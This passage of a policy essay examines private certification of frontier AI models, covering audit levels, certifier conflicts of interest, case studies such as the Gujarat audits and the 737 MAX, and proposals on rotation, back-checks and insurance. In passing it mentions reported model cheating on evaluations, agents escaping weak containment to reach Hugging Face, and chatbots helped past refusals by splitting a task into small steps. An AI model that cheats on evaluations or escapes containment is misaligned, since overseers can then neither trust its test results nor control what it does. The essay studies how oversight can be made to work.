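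The first two levels are affordable for large developers. Brundage and colleagues estimate, with very high uncertainty, that a first-level audit could cost $300,000 to $600,000 and a second-level audit $1 million or more. Companies in the FRONTIER Act's top tier have each spent at least $10 billion on AI development, so $1 million would be at most 0.01% of what any of them has spent. The third and fourth levels could cost several million dollars a year, and in January 2026 the methods for them did not yet exist. Brundage and colleagues thought that, with enough investment, the third might become possible in early 2027 and the fourth late that year. For the near term, they recommend the first level for all frontier AI and the second for the leading developers.

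The access that the FRONTIER Act gives an IVO could be enough for a second-level conclusion. The IVO would also have to describe any material limit on that access in its report. Any certification scheme could copy this simple rule, and in a case like SecureBio's, readers would learn that the testers had only four days.

### Accurate findings about the wrong thing

A certifier can be right about everything it examined and still mislead people about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error".

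Suppose a certifier spends three months testing a developer's public chatbot and correctly finds that it refuses dangerous requests. The developer also has an internal version with fewer restrictions and another adapted for a large customer. Anyone who treats the finding as a judgment of the whole company will overlook both. A month later, the developer lets the chatbot use new tools and relaxes one of its filters. The finding may no longer hold, even though the underlying model is the same.

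The chatbot might also refuse a dangerous request in a conversation but help with it when someone connects it to software that breaks the job into many small steps. Or the developer might protect its stored weights poorly, even if its public service is secure. A thief who copied the weights could run the model without any of the safeguards the certifier had tested. Brundage and colleagues report that at least two frontier AI companies have already had AI research secrets stolen.

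They propose that auditors state their assumptions, and that a finding lapse automatically when an important assumption stops being true. Such a certificate might read: "Between 1 and 28 March, we tested version 4.2, with web access on and the safety filters off. It scored below the limit in the published standard on both biology tests. This statement lapses if the developer changes the model or its tools." Another certifier could repeat the tests, and a customer could tell when the certificate had expired.

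A certificate that a model scored low on two biology tests would not show that it is safe to release, because a public body would still have to decide whether those scores are enough to justify releasing it.

### Bad models among the certified ones

Even a certifier with a clear standard, good tests and full access will sometimes pass a model that should have failed. Suppose 100 models come up for certification and 10 fall short of the standard. A careful certifier catches 8 of the 10, while a careless one catches 4. Neither refuses a model that meets the standard.

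| | Careful certifier | Careless certifier |
|---|---|---|
| Bad models caught | 8 of 10 | 4 of 10 |
| Models certified | 92 | 96 |
| Bad models among those certified | 2 | 6 |
| Share of certified models that are bad | About 2% | About 6% |

A certificate from the careless certifier would still be right about 94% of the time, mainly because 90 of the 100 models were fine. A customer who had bought several certified models without trouble might reasonably think well of either certifier, although the careless one lets through three times as many bad models as the other.

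Comparing their records would not quickly identify the careful certifier either. If each bad model had a one-in-ten chance of causing visible harm within a year, the chance of a year without an incident would be 81% for the careful certifier and 53% for the careless one. At the pace Epoch AI found, developers would take more than a decade to produce 100 leading frontier models.

A certifier should also be judged by how many good models it refuses, because it could catch all ten bad ones by refusing everything. If the careful certifier also wrongly refused nine of the 90 good models, more than half of its 17 refusals would be mistakes. The developers of those nine would lose sales, and the public would be unable to use the models.

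A regulator could learn more by testing the certifiers directly. It could train known flaws into some models and see which flaws each certifier found. This would take weeks instead of years. It would measure only how well certifiers find flaws that the regulator had thought of, but it would still expose a certifier that was hardly looking.

Incident reports would also help, because they could reveal what a certifier missed when it passed the model involved. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on implementing California's frontier transparency law, says the state will need to make sure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents.

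### The same limits on a government reviewer

A government agency that reviewed models itself would face most of these problems. It would use the same tests, so it would get the same three answers about GPT-5.6 Sol. Its reviewers could make the same abstraction errors, and its mistaken approvals would be just as hard to count. CFR observes that no institution, public or private, has evaluated frontier models at scale. Apollo Research (2026) warns that without deeper access, governments and outside evaluators may soon struggle to verify safety claims about loss of control.

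An agency would still have classified intelligence and would not depend on developers' fees. It could also apply one standard to every developer, though if it chose a bad test, there might be no rival reviewer with a better one. If two reviewers disagreed about the odds of an epidemic, as the two IVOs did, officials would have the authority to choose between one in 1,000 and one in 100, but they would not have good evidence for either estimate.

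Finding a problem also doesn't ensure that the company will fix it. Broadband Breakfast reported that Miranda Bogen, who co-wrote the CDT paper, said outside testers "can't change companies' behavior without a complementary suite of tools". The power to refuse a release would be one of those tools, whether a certifier or a regulator held it.

Both kinds of reviewer face what Ziosi and colleagues call an "evidence dilemma". If governments act before they understand the risks, they may entrench rules that don't work, but if they wait, people may come to serious harm. California's law is an attempt to avoid this dilemma by trusting companies to design their own precautions and disclose the evidence for them, while government bodies verify their claims. The Carnegie report calls this a critical first step and says California will need to strengthen its system for evaluating models.

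The time a law allows can matter more than whether the reviewer is public or private. The American AI Security Act would give the NSA 30 days with a model, or 60 at most, about as long as a first-level audit takes. Unless NSA staff began work before the developer finished training, they could probably report only that they had looked for certain dangerous abilities and not found them. A private IVO that had spent a year inside the company could check much more.

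## What happens when the certifier is paid by the firm it certifies

A certifier that has spent a year inside a company will know it well and will usually want to keep the contract. If the company is paying, a bad report may end that contract. Company auditors and fund administrators face the same temptation to go easy on a client, and many still do honest work. Whether a certifier gives in depends largely on how much it would gain from issuing a false certificate and how much it could lose.

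### When honesty pays

Suppose a certifier finds that a model fails the published standard. It can report the failure, or it can sign the certificate and hope that nobody finds out. A certifier that cares only about money will be honest when **q × L is greater than r × V**, where:

- q is the chance that someone catches the false certificate and punishes the certifier;
- L is what the certifier then loses, such as its licence, its other clients or a fine;
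- r is how much a failing report raises the chance of losing the client;
- V is the value of that client's future fees.

If a developer pays its certifier $3 million a year and would otherwise stay for ten years, V is $30 million. If a failing report makes the developer 50 percentage points more likely to leave, r is 0.5, and honesty costs the certifier $15 million on average. For honesty to pay, L has to be above $150 million if the chance of punishment is one in ten, and above $750 million if it is one in fifty.

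Few certifiers have $750 million to lose. A fine of that size would deter a firm worth $60 million no more than a $60 million fine would, since either would bankrupt it. The chance of punishment would then have to be above 25% to deter it.

The worst penalty is often the loss of a licence, which costs the certifier the fees of all its clients. If it has n clients of equal value, L is n × V. V then appears on both sides and cancels out, so honesty pays when q is greater than r/n. With r still at 0.5:

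| Clients of equal value | Honesty pays if the chance of punishment is above |
|---|---|
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | about 17% |
| 10 | 5% |
| 50 | 1% |

A certifier with 50 clients would be foolish to risk losing 49 of them to please one. If six frontier developers were split equally between two certifiers, each certifier would have only three clients, and a regulator would have to catch about one false certificate in six.

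The condition doesn't account for the many people who won't sign a false statement at any price. But it also leaves out the money a certifier can save by skipping the tests if it never intends to fail anyone.

A developer that chooses its certifier may also get a wrong certificate without anyone cheating. Suppose five honest certifiers each have a 20% chance of passing a particular bad model by mistake. If the developer can try them in turn until one passes the model, the chance of a wrong certificate rises from 20% to about 67%, assuming the certifiers' mistakes are independent.

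### Whether the payer changes the verdict

The best evidence comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996, plants there with a high potential to pollute have had to hire a private auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures emissions and reports to the state's pollution regulator. Although auditors can lose their official certification for filing false reports, the regulator didn't believe the reports and made little use of them. Plants paid an average of about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant cost around 40,000, so some auditors presumably skipped some measurements.

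For *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran a two-year experiment with the regulator at 473 plants. About half the plants kept hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund, repeated some of their measurements and, in the second year, paid them more for accuracy. To check how much the plants really polluted, the researchers sent independent engineering colleges to take the same measurements at the same places.

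Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for airborne particles, while independent readings showed that 59% did. Auditors also reported that 73% of plants were just under the limit, at 75% to 100% of it, compared with only 19% in the independent readings. Across all the pollutants, 29% of auditors' readings falsely showed compliance. Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to report compliance falsely.

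Poor skill can't explain the difference. Careless measurement would have produced errors on both sides of the limit, but these errors mostly favoured the plants. Some audit firms also worked under both systems at the same time, with the same equipment and experience. Duflo and colleagues compared each of these firms' reports across the two systems and found that they were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants that had not hired the firm.

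The plants also responded, cutting their average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations. Most of the drop came from the dirtiest plants, which could expect the heaviest penalties. The share of readings within the legal limits barely changed.

The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show how much of the improvement came from ending client payment alone. The old system was also unusually bad, with fees below the cost of the work. But the same audit firms in Gujarat became much more honest once honest reporting was in their financial interest. This weighs against the argument, made by some psychologists, that auditors who are deeply involved in a client's interests can't stay impartial even if they try.

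The history of bond ratings shows the effect of who pays more clearly. A rating agency grades how likely a borrower is to repay its debts. Moody's began charging the companies that issue bonds in 1970, while its rival Standard and Poor's (S&P) kept charging investors until July 1974. *Does it matter who pays for bond ratings?* (Jiang, Stanford and Xie, 2012) compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds before and after S&P switched to charging issuers.

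While only Moody's charged issuers, it gave higher ratings than S&P. After S&P began charging them too in July 1974, its ratings rose until the difference disappeared. A stronger economy would have raised both agencies' ratings, so it can't account for S&P catching up. In a summary of their work, Jiang and colleagues put the average increase at about a fifth of a rating category, enough to cut the issuer's interest rate by about 0.1 percentage points and save it $51,000 a year in 1974 dollars. S&P's ratings rose only for bonds that were likely to bring in higher fees or whose issuers had more to gain from a better rating. The condition would predict this, since V is larger for a client that pays more.

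Higher ratings aren't necessarily less accurate, however. *The impact of issuer-pay on corporate bond rating properties* (2014) finds that after agencies began charging issuers, they became more accurate and timely at predicting default relative to agencies that investors paid. S&P may have been too harsh before 1974, or the new fees may have paid for better analysis. Charging issuers seems to have affected the ratings, but whether it made them less useful is still disputed. Nobody could defend the Gujarat auditors in this way, because the independent readings showed that they were wrong.

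### How competition can reward leniency

AI Frontiers notes that supporters of private certification expect competition to keep certifiers rigorous. But when clients want to pass, having more certifiers makes it easier for them to leave a strict one, which raises r.

Car owners in New York State must have their vehicles' emissions tested, and they choose which private garage does it. The state sets the price, which was about $27 around New York City and $11 elsewhere when Bennett, Pierce and colleagues studied the market for *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (2013). A garage therefore earned the same fee whether a car passed or failed, but most garages also did repairs, and owners whose cars failed were 11% less likely to come back the following year. Their future business was worth far more than the test fee. Service and repairs on a 2006 Jeep Grand Cherokee, for example, cost an estimated $2,200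 a year, and garages typically kept about half of such revenue as gross profit.

The study covers 28 million tests at 11,423 facilities between 2007 and 2010. Each extra competitor within 0.2 miles raised the chance that a car would pass by less than 0.1 percentage points. Only 7% of cars failed, so for each extra competitor, about one in every 100 cars that should have failed passed instead.

Bennett and colleagues adjusted for each car's make, model, age and mileage, since busy areas might simply have better cars. They did not observe cheating directly, so they looked for patterns that only leniency would explain. Nearby competitors made no such difference at facilities that tested only their own organisation's vehicles and had no customers to lose. Competition had a much larger effect on cars built before 2001, whose tests were easier to manipulate, and almost none on newer cars. It also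 had little effect on luxury cars, whose owners were less likely to switch garages. California's regulator had reached a similar conclusion from its own enforcement cases, in which some garages seemed to pass cars improperly to win customers' loyalty.

New garages responded to competitors more strongly than established ones did. The new garages had few regular customers and could not attract any by charging less, and 40% of them closed within a year. All AI certifiers would be new firms at first, although they would probably have more money than a new garage.

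New York did try to catch cheats. In 2010 it carried out nearly 7,000 open and undercover audits, at least one at every garage. It revoked 66 licences and suspended 109, or about two for every 100 garages. But the average garage tested around 600 cars a year, so the chance that any one false pass would lead to punishment was tiny.

California's SB 813, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 and which takes effect in January 2027, will let an IVO take payment from the company it assesses only if the fee doesn't depend on the result. That should prevent a company from paying extra to pass. But New York's garages also charged a fixed fee, and they were still tempted by the customer's future business. An IVO would likewise want its contract renewed.

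### The 737 MAX and the Brumadinho dam

The FAA lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying the company's aircraft. They act for the government, but Boeing pays their salaries, which makes them more dependent on the company than an outside certifier would be.

Boeing's 737 MAX had new flight control software, called MCAS, that could push the aircraft's nose down. In October 2018 and March 2019, false readings from a sensor activated MCAS on two flights, and the pilots could not regain control. The crashes killed 346 people, according to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the committee's Democratic staff.

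Fierce Electronics' *Federal audit of Boeing 737 Max certification questions lack of FAA oversight* reports that by 2016 the FAA had delegated 87% of the aircraft's certification to Boeing, including the plans that covered MCAS. A committee found several cases in which Boeing employees working on the FAA's behalf did not tell the agency about possible safety problems. According to Business Jet Traveler, one of them raised concerns inside Boeing in 2016 but did not pass them on to the FAA, and Boeing did not change the design adequately. The employee was evidently able to recognize a problem, and plausibly told only Boeing because they worked there.

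Other failures had less to do with who paid. The Department of Transportation's internal watchdog, the OIG, found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the established certification process. But the FAA's guidance did not adequately cover new technology in an old type of aircraft, and the agency did not fully understand Boeing's safety assessments of MCAS until after the first crash. An independent engineer with the same guidance and information might also have approved the software.

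Boeing also withheld important evidence. According to the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure (2020), a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to diagnose an unexpected MCAS activation in a simulator and called the result "catastrophic". Federal guidelines assume that pilots will respond within four seconds. No rule required Boeing to disclose the test. Paying certifiers from another source would not have given them the result, though a certifier with no ties to Boeing might have been more willing to ask for it.

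The Brazilian mining company Vale hired and paid the outside engineers who declared its dams stable. In 2018 the Brazilian subsidiary of TÜV SÜD, a German testing firm, signed declarations that a dam holding back iron ore waste at Brumadinho was stable. The dam collapsed on 25 January 2019 and killed 270 people.

Engineers express a dam's stability as the ratio of its strength to the load on it, so a dam with a ratio of 1 is on the point of failing. TÜV SÜD's engineers calculated a ratio of 1.09 for one important way the dam could fail, but experts advising Vale had recommended at least 1.3. In May 2018, a TÜV SÜD engineer predicted in an email that Vale would press the firm to say whether it would sign if the dam did not pass.

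In January 2020, state prosecutors charged 16 people with homicide, five of them from TÜV SÜD. The prosecutors alleged that Vale had replaced another consultancy that would not sign the dam's stability certificate. The US Securities and Exchange Commission sued Vale in 2022 for misleading investors, alleging that it had manipulated dam audits and obtained fraudulent stability certificates. Vale settled the following year for $55.9 million without admitting the allegations. TÜV SÜD has denied legal responsibility for the collapse.

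If the prosecutors' account is right, Vale's power to choose and replace its certifier mattered a great deal, and more than any lack of skill, because the engineers had found the low ratio themselves. But the rules also seem to have let them choose a lower minimum than Vale's advisers recommended. A certifier under pressure can give way more easily when the standard is vague, because it can tell itself that it has made a technical judgement. An IVO deciding whether a model's benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk would have at least as much discretion.

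### Reputation, and the weaknesses of public regulators

Defenders of the client-pays model argue that a certifier's reputation keeps it honest. If investors stop trusting a credit rating agency's ratings, companies have no reason to buy them. The Progressive Policy Institute, an American think tank, says the ratings market seems to produce consistently high-quality ratings even though issuers pay, and asks whether product safety certification could learn from it. The 2014 finding about defaults supports this view, and Arthur Andersen's collapse shows how much a certifier can lose.

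Reputation works best as a check on certifiers when the people who rely on a certificate can discover its mistakes and act on them. Investors can compare ratings with defaults and stop trusting a bad agency. In New York, the car's owner benefited from a false pass on the emissions test, and the neighbours who breathed the exhaust did not choose the garage, so a reputation for leniency helped garages win business. Duflo and colleagues point out that such a reputation also helped auditors in Gujarat win further work.

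AI customers would probably value strict certification more for some risks than for others. A hospital that buys a model to summarise patients' records would want a strict certifier to check how often it makes mistakes, because the hospital would suffer from them. It would have much less reason to pay extra for a strict check on whether the model could help someone make a virus. A certifier's concern for its reputation is therefore a better safeguard when it certifies reliability than when it certifies safety from catastrophic risk.

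A valuable reputation can't protect the public if the certifier's managers would rather have the money now. Moody's had charged issuers for about thirty years before it became a separate listed company in 2000. Employees later told Congress that the culture changed after the listing, and that managers encouraged them to focus on revenue and market share. Issuers paid for ratings both before and after the listing, so that arrangement alone can't explain the change.

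Public regulators can also put a company's interests first, even when the company doesn't pay them to certify it. According to Axios' *House report says errors at Boeing and FAA led to 737 MAX* (2020), FAA managers overruled the agency's own technical experts "at the behest of Boeing". FAA employees said in a survey that they thought management was more concerned with helping the industry achieve its goals. The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure calls this "regulatory capture", meaning that an agency serves the industry it is supposed to control. Officials may want a large domestic employer to succeed, or may hope to work for it one day.

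An agency can also have too little money or too few staff. Gujarat's regulator was responsible for about 20,000 plants, and the state's High Court introduced private audits in 1996 because it considered official inspections a failure. The Department of Transportation's inspector general found that FAA engineers in the office overseeing Boeing struggled to balance oversight with their certification work. CAISI, with its $15 million budget, would face a similar shortage if Congress asked it to approve frontier models.

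These are good reasons not to assume that an agency would be stricter than a certifier. But Gujarat's regulator was willing to act when it had evidence. In the year before the experiment, it had the water or electricity cut off at about one in ten of the study's plants. It mainly lacked information it could believe, which the auditors were supposed to supply.

### AI certifiers and the people who pay them

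Under the main proposals for IVOs, developers would typically choose and pay the IVO that certifies them, according to AI Frontiers. Only a few companies are large enough for the top tier of the FRONTIER Act, so each IVO would have few clients. The bill would also protect IVOs from almost all claims over a catastrophe. The main threat to an IVO would therefore probably be losing its licence, and with so few clients it would have little business to lose.

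The developer's freedom to leave also depends on the law. Under the FRONTIER Act, the largest developers would have to keep an IVO but could switch to another. Connecticut's pilot is voluntary, and so is the scheme California has yet to set up under SB 813. In either state, a developer could respond to a bad report by going without a certifier, so licensing only one certifier would not solve the problem.

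Many leading evaluators don't depend on developers' fees. METR has said on its website that it runs on donations and has not accepted payment from AI companies for its evaluations, though they have given it free access to models and computing credits. The UK's AI Security Institute is part of a government department and uses public money. Apollo Research started in 2023 with philanthropic grants. Commercial firms also do this work, including Irregular, a security company that has tested models for OpenAI and Anthropic and announced in September 2025 that it had raised $80 million from investors.

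An evaluator funded by donations takes no fee from developers, but it still needs them to give it access to unreleased models. Its donors may lose interest if it is always months behind. For such an evaluator, V is the value of future access. SecureBio had to accept four working days with OpenAI's Astra, and METR had to let OpenAI's communications and legal staff approve its post about GPT-5.6 Sol.

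METR still published its findings about the model's cheating. Five months later, in November 2026, OpenAI named METR among the evaluators it had made new agreements with. An evaluator therefore doesn't always lose access after publishing an unflattering report. But METR is unusually well known, and OpenAI would have attracted criticism by excluding it, so a small new certifier could not count on the same treatment.

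Donors to evaluators can also have a financial interest in AI developers. Jaan Tallinn, who helped create Skype, led Anthropic's first large funding round in 2021 and is a major donor to AI safety organisations. Such a donor may well want strict evaluations, and there is no sign that Tallinn has asked for lenient ones. But to show its independence, an evaluator would have to disclose its donors and the shares they own, as well as whether developers pay it.

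People also move between AI companies and the organisations that evaluate their models. Beth Barnes worked at OpenAI before founding METR. Paul Christiano, another former OpenAI researcher, founded the organisation from which METR grew and later became head of AI safety at CAISI's predecessor. Geoffrey Irving worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind before joining the British institute as its chief scientist. This experience is useful because someone who has trained a large model knows where its problems are likely to be and which of the company's answers to doubt.

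It can also make a tester more reluctant to publish a damaging result. The tester may have friends at the company or still own shares in it. A tester at a nonprofit may hope for a job at a developer, which can offer much higher pay. The condition then applies to the individual as well as the firm, with V as the value of the job. Neither a fixed fee nor a donation to the tester's employer would remove that temptation.

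## Rules that protect a certifier's independence

Laws can't stop a tester from hoping for a better-paid job at an AI company, but they can change how much a certifier gains and risks by signing a false certificate. A certifier that cares only about money is honest when q × L is greater than r × V, where q is the chance of punishment, L is the resulting loss, r is how much failing a client raises the chance of losing it, and V is that client's future fees. The table shows which of these four variables each rule would change, and compares California's SB 813 with what the FRONTIER Act would require of IVOs.

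| Rule | What it changes | SB 813 | FRONTIER Act, for IVOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fee tied to the result | Removes a bonus on top of r × V | Yes | Left to regulations |
| No financial interest in the client | Removes another source of gain | Only if it affects judgement | Left to regulations |
| Regulator assigns the certifier | r | No | No |
| Payment from a common pool | r and V | No | No |
| Random back-checks | q | No | Checks possible, but not random or compulsory |
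| Rotation | V | No | No |
| Report to government and client together | q | No | Yes |
| Loss of licence when certified models fail | L | No | Yes, with an exception |
| Liability for false statements | L | No special rule | Knowing falsehoods banned, but broad immunity from lawsuits |

### Fees and financial interests

SB 813, in the text that GovBuddy reproduces, lets an IVO accept payment from the company it assesses "at reasonable market rates", but forbids making any payment depend on the result. The FRONTIER Act has a similar ban for the yearly compliance auditor. It also forbids a developer to hire an auditor if either has "a financial interest in the other". Illinois has adopted both bans for its mandatory audits, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026)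 adds that the state has detailed rules on screening auditors for conflicts of interest.

These bans are useful, but they leave most of the incentive to issue a false certificate. Suppose a certifier would lose $15 million on average by failing a client, and the client also offers a $2 million bonus for a pass. Banning the bonus reduces the incentive from $17 million to $15 million. A ban on shareholdings could matter more. If the certifier owned $50 million of the client's shares and a blocked release would cut their price by 10%, failing the client would cost it another $5 million.

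The FRONTIER Act leaves the details of IVOs' independence rules to the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, but it requires regulations on conflicts of interest and funding. IVOs would have to report their funding sources and audit the independence of their own staff and leaders. An applicant would have to demonstrate its "independence from the artificial intelligence industry", and would lose its licence if a later change compromised that independence. The Under Secretary could ban shareholdings and fees tied to results, or require only disclosure. The word "industry" also needs interpretation. Taken literally, it could exclude an evaluator that accepts free computing credits from a developer, yet the bill expects developers to retain IVOs and presumably to pay them.

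California's AB 1405 has the most specific rules on personal conflicts. According to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), nobody working on an audit may seek or accept a job with the audited company until the audit is over. An audit firm also may not audit its own work, or assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, had an important role at the company in the subject of the audit. Legislators removed an earlier provision that would have barred auditors from joining the company for 12 months after the audit, so an auditor can apply for a job there as soon as the audit ends.

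The law will cover audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law, so it might not cover a voluntary test of a model's hacking ability. Auditors will have to register by 2029.

### Who chooses the certifier

If a regulator assigns the certifier, a developer can't replace it after a bad report, and r falls close to zero. The developer also can't try several certifiers until one passes its model. The Gujarat experiment, in which assigned auditors gave far fewer false passes, is good evidence for this rule, though the researchers also changed the auditors' pay and checked their work.

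A drawback of random assignment is that a poor certifier gets as much work as a good one. The regulator could give more assignments to certifiers whose findings are confirmed when someone repeats their tests, so that certifiers would earn more by being accurate. Developers would also need a way to object to a particular certifier, for instance one that was advising a rival on its next model.

With a common pool, six developers might each pay $3 million a year into a fund, and the regulator would pay certifiers from it at set rates. A pool achieves little if developers still choose their certifiers, because a certifier then still has to please the developer. If certifiers are assigned instead, the pool prevents developers from paying late or bargaining the price down until the certifier can't afford proper tests. Plants in Gujarat paid auditors less than a proper audit cost. SB 813's "reasonable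 market rates" wouldn't necessarily prevent such underpayment, because the market rate may itself be too low.

The FRONTIER Act makes each very large developer retain its own IVO. The Under Secretary could make other rules "reasonably necessary" to run the licensing system, but a court might doubt that this power includes choosing the IVO, so Congress would do better to specify in the bill who chooses. The bill already makes large developers pay fees to cover the cost of their registration, and these fees are a model for a common pool.

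### Checking the certifier's work

Random back-checks raise q, and an AI regulator could afford to do enough of them. New York's inspectors could check only a tiny fraction of millions of emissions tests, whereas six developers with two IVO reports each per year would produce only 12. If each IVO had three clients, the regulator would need to catch about one false report in six. If repeating an assessment exposes a false report 80% of the time, the regulator would have to repeat about 21% of the assessments, or two or three a year. At roughly $1 million each, that would cost about $3 million a year.

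Under the FRONTIER Act, the Under Secretary could order an assessment to "reproduce or validate assessment findings". IVOs and developers would have to keep the reports and supporting materials for five years. But the bill doesn't require a different IVO to do the new assessment, and an IVO checking its own findings has an obvious incentive to confirm them. The bill also doesn't specify that a developer must keep the exact version of the model that the IVO tested. Without that version, nobody could properly repeat the tests.

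California will rely more on complaints. Under AB 1405, auditors must keep their evidence for at least ten years, and the public can report misconduct to the state, which may then investigate. The law also protects auditors' employees who come forward. Complaints are useful when an insider is willing to talk, but a random check can find a false audit report that nobody has complained about.

Sending reports to the government and the client at the same time also raises q, because the client can't withhold a critical report from the government. The FRONTIER Act requires this for IVOs' assessments, but the yearly compliance auditor reports to the developer, which later sends the government a redacted copy. AB 1405 also has the auditor give its report to the company it audited.

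The developer may still learn of the findings before the IVO finishes its report. If an IVO's staff mention a failed test in a meeting, the developer has time to press them to soften the wording. Congress could require IVOs to keep their drafts and record any changes the developer requested. Gujarat's auditors also reported to the regulator, and many of their readings were false, so requiring IVOs to report to the regulator mainly protects honest reports from suppression.

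### Rotation

Rotation makes a developer change certifier after a fixed term, which reduces how much the client is worth to each certifier. At $3 million a year, a client that would have stayed for ten years is worth $30 million, but only $9 million if it has to leave after three. The next certifier may also find something that the previous one missed or concealed.

Rotation helps less than it appears to when the main penalty is the loss of a licence, because if every client is worth $9 million instead of $30 million, the certifier also has less to lose. If the certifier has three clients, the regulator still has to catch about one false certificate in six to deter false certification. Rotation helps most in the last year of a contract, when the certifier will lose the client whatever it reports. But if developers choose each new certifier, a certifier known for leniency may attract other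 clients.

Each change also wastes knowledge. A certifier that has spent three years inside a company knows where to look, and its replacement could need months to catch up. To limit this loss in financial auditing, American law requires the lead partner on a listed company's audit to step down after five years but lets the firm stay. That may prevent the partner from getting too close to the client, but the firm still wants to keep the fees. Researchers disagree about whether changing the whole firm improves financial audits.

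### Losing the licence and paying for false statements

Guernsey's regulator can exclude an administrator that signs a defective declaration. SB 813 also focuses on the certifier's conduct. The state must consider misrepresentations, conflicts of interest, poor records, cybersecurity lapses, departures from appropriate standards, and conduct that casts doubt on an IVO's integrity or competence when deciding whether to suspend or end its designation.

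The FRONTIER Act would also require the Under Secretary to revoke an IVO's licence if the models it had verified fell short of the benchmark, unless the IVO had recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This could punish careless work that doesn't show up in the file, but it would also give IVOs a reason to protect themselves by reporting too much. An IVO that listed 40 weaknesses in every report, with a remedy for each, would probably have mentioned the one that later mattered. The Under Secretary would have trouble telling which of the 40 were urgent unless the rules made IVOs rank them.

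Officials may also hesitate to use such a severe penalty, and the bill offers few lighter ones. Its daily fines for breaking the IVO rules apply only to developers. An IVO may not "knowingly make a material misrepresentation", and one that did would presumably lose its licence. It might also face prosecution under the general federal law against false statements to the government.

Victims could rarely sue an IVO. Suppose an IVO invents its test results, and the model later helps criminals do $2 billion of damage to hospital equipment without injuring anyone. The hospitals could recover nothing from the IVO, because the U.S. House of Representatives' text makes an exception to the IVO's immunity only for death and serious physical injury. If patients died, their families would need "clear and convincing evidence" of wilful misconduct, and they couldn't demand the IVO's documents until it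 had had a chance to ask the court to dismiss the case.

Some immunity is sensible, since few firms would apply for a licence if an honest mistake about an epidemic could bankrupt them. But that doesn't justify protecting an IVO that lies. Congress could keep the immunity for honest mistakes and increase L by fining an IVO several years' fees for a knowingly or recklessly false report, whether or not anyone was harmed.

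### Replacing the certifier with an insurer

Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, doubts that a regulator could supervise IVOs well enough to keep them honest. In an AI Frontiers essay, he proposes requiring frontier developers to buy liability insurance, which pays for harm they cause to others. The insurer would either assess the developer or hire an evaluator to do it. Government would set the minimum coverage and make sure that insurers could pay claims.

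Suppose an insurer sells a policy that covers up to $1 billion and estimates a 1% chance each year of paying the full amount. It expects to lose $10 million a year and might charge $15 million. If the real chance is 3%, its expected loss is $30 million, twice what it charges, so it would be willing to pay $1 million for an evaluation that revealed the mistake. An evaluator hired by the insurer would have a client that wants an accurate answer, because the insurer would lose money when harm occurred, even if no regulator had noticed a false report.

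Weil's main example is Underwriters Laboratories, which tests electrical and other products. It began in 1894 with backing from fire insurers, who had to pay when buildings burned. Manufacturers pay for its tests today, which he thinks works because the people who buy a product are usually the ones it might injure, but much of the risk from frontier AI falls on people who never bought the product. An insurer can also have a broader interest in safety than any one customer. In a post on whether frontier AI companies have enough incentive to take care, LawAI gives the example of a fire insurer that covers most of a neighbourhood. The insurer benefits when one house becomes fire-resistant, because the houses around it are safer too.

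**Insurance is weakest for the largest disasters.** An insurer that sells a $1 billion policy pays at most $1 billion, even if the damage is $1 trillion. Weil accepts that for extreme, very unlikely catastrophes, an insurer has no more at stake than a paid auditor. He would make insurers disclose their risk assessments, hold them liable for false ones, and keep public oversight of risks that don't affect the premium. Government would therefore still need experts to judge some of the most serious risks.

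He also argues that the precautions that prevent ordinary claims reduce catastrophic risk. This is plausible for containment, which was weak enough to let OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face. It is less convincing for a filter that blocks questions about viruses, which may prevent very few ordinary claims, so an insurer would have little financial reason to test it thoroughly.

The incentive also depends on liability law, since an insurer pays only what the developer legally owes. If a hospital can't prove that the developer was careless, the insurer may pay nothing for a preventable attack. Trout (2024) proposes making developers strictly liable for uninsurable AI risks, so victims would not have to prove carelessness.

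**Insurers also have few past AI losses on which to base a price.** Weil replies that insurers covered satellite launches before they had a loss history for them, and formed pools to insure nuclear reactors under a 1957 law. That law also capped reactor operators' liability and provided government cover above the private insurance, so the nuclear case is a better precedent for a partnership with government than for private insurance alone.

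Some insurers would rather avoid AI risk. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* cites a Financial Times report that AIG, Great American and WR Berkley asked regulators for permission to limit their liability for mistakes by AI agents and chatbots. *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains that insurers can't see which models their customers use or whether the promised safeguards exist. Cyber insurance took about 20 years to mature, without insurers developing a way to verify customers' precautions. Weil would make cover compulsory, which could overcome developers' reluctance to buy it, but insurers would still need reliable information. CSIS proposes licensed IVOs and federal support for the insurance market. A commentary in Fortune (2026) argues that insurers need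 trusted outside verification before they can cover catastrophic AI risk.

Insurance could change who hires the certifier without replacing the certifier. This would work only if the insurer were independent of the developer. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025), whose author works for an AI insurance company, suggests barring "pure captives", insurers that a company sets up to cover only itself. Such an insurer would have little reason to disagree with its owner.

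For losses above an insurance policy's limit, Weil suggests requiring all frontier developers to share the cost of a catastrophe that any of them causes, which would give each a reason to care about its rivals' precautions. *Making Extreme AI Risk Tradeable*, an AI Frontiers article by Weil and Reti, proposes catastrophe bonds. Investors would earn a high return but lose money if a specified disaster occurred. Trout prefers a compulsory government programme that would charge developers according to their risk. Officials would then have to estimate that risk, a task Weil hoped to leave to insurers. Trout also acknowledges that a government couldn't pay for an existential catastrophe, so even this programme would not give every risk a meaningful price.

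### Too few certifiers

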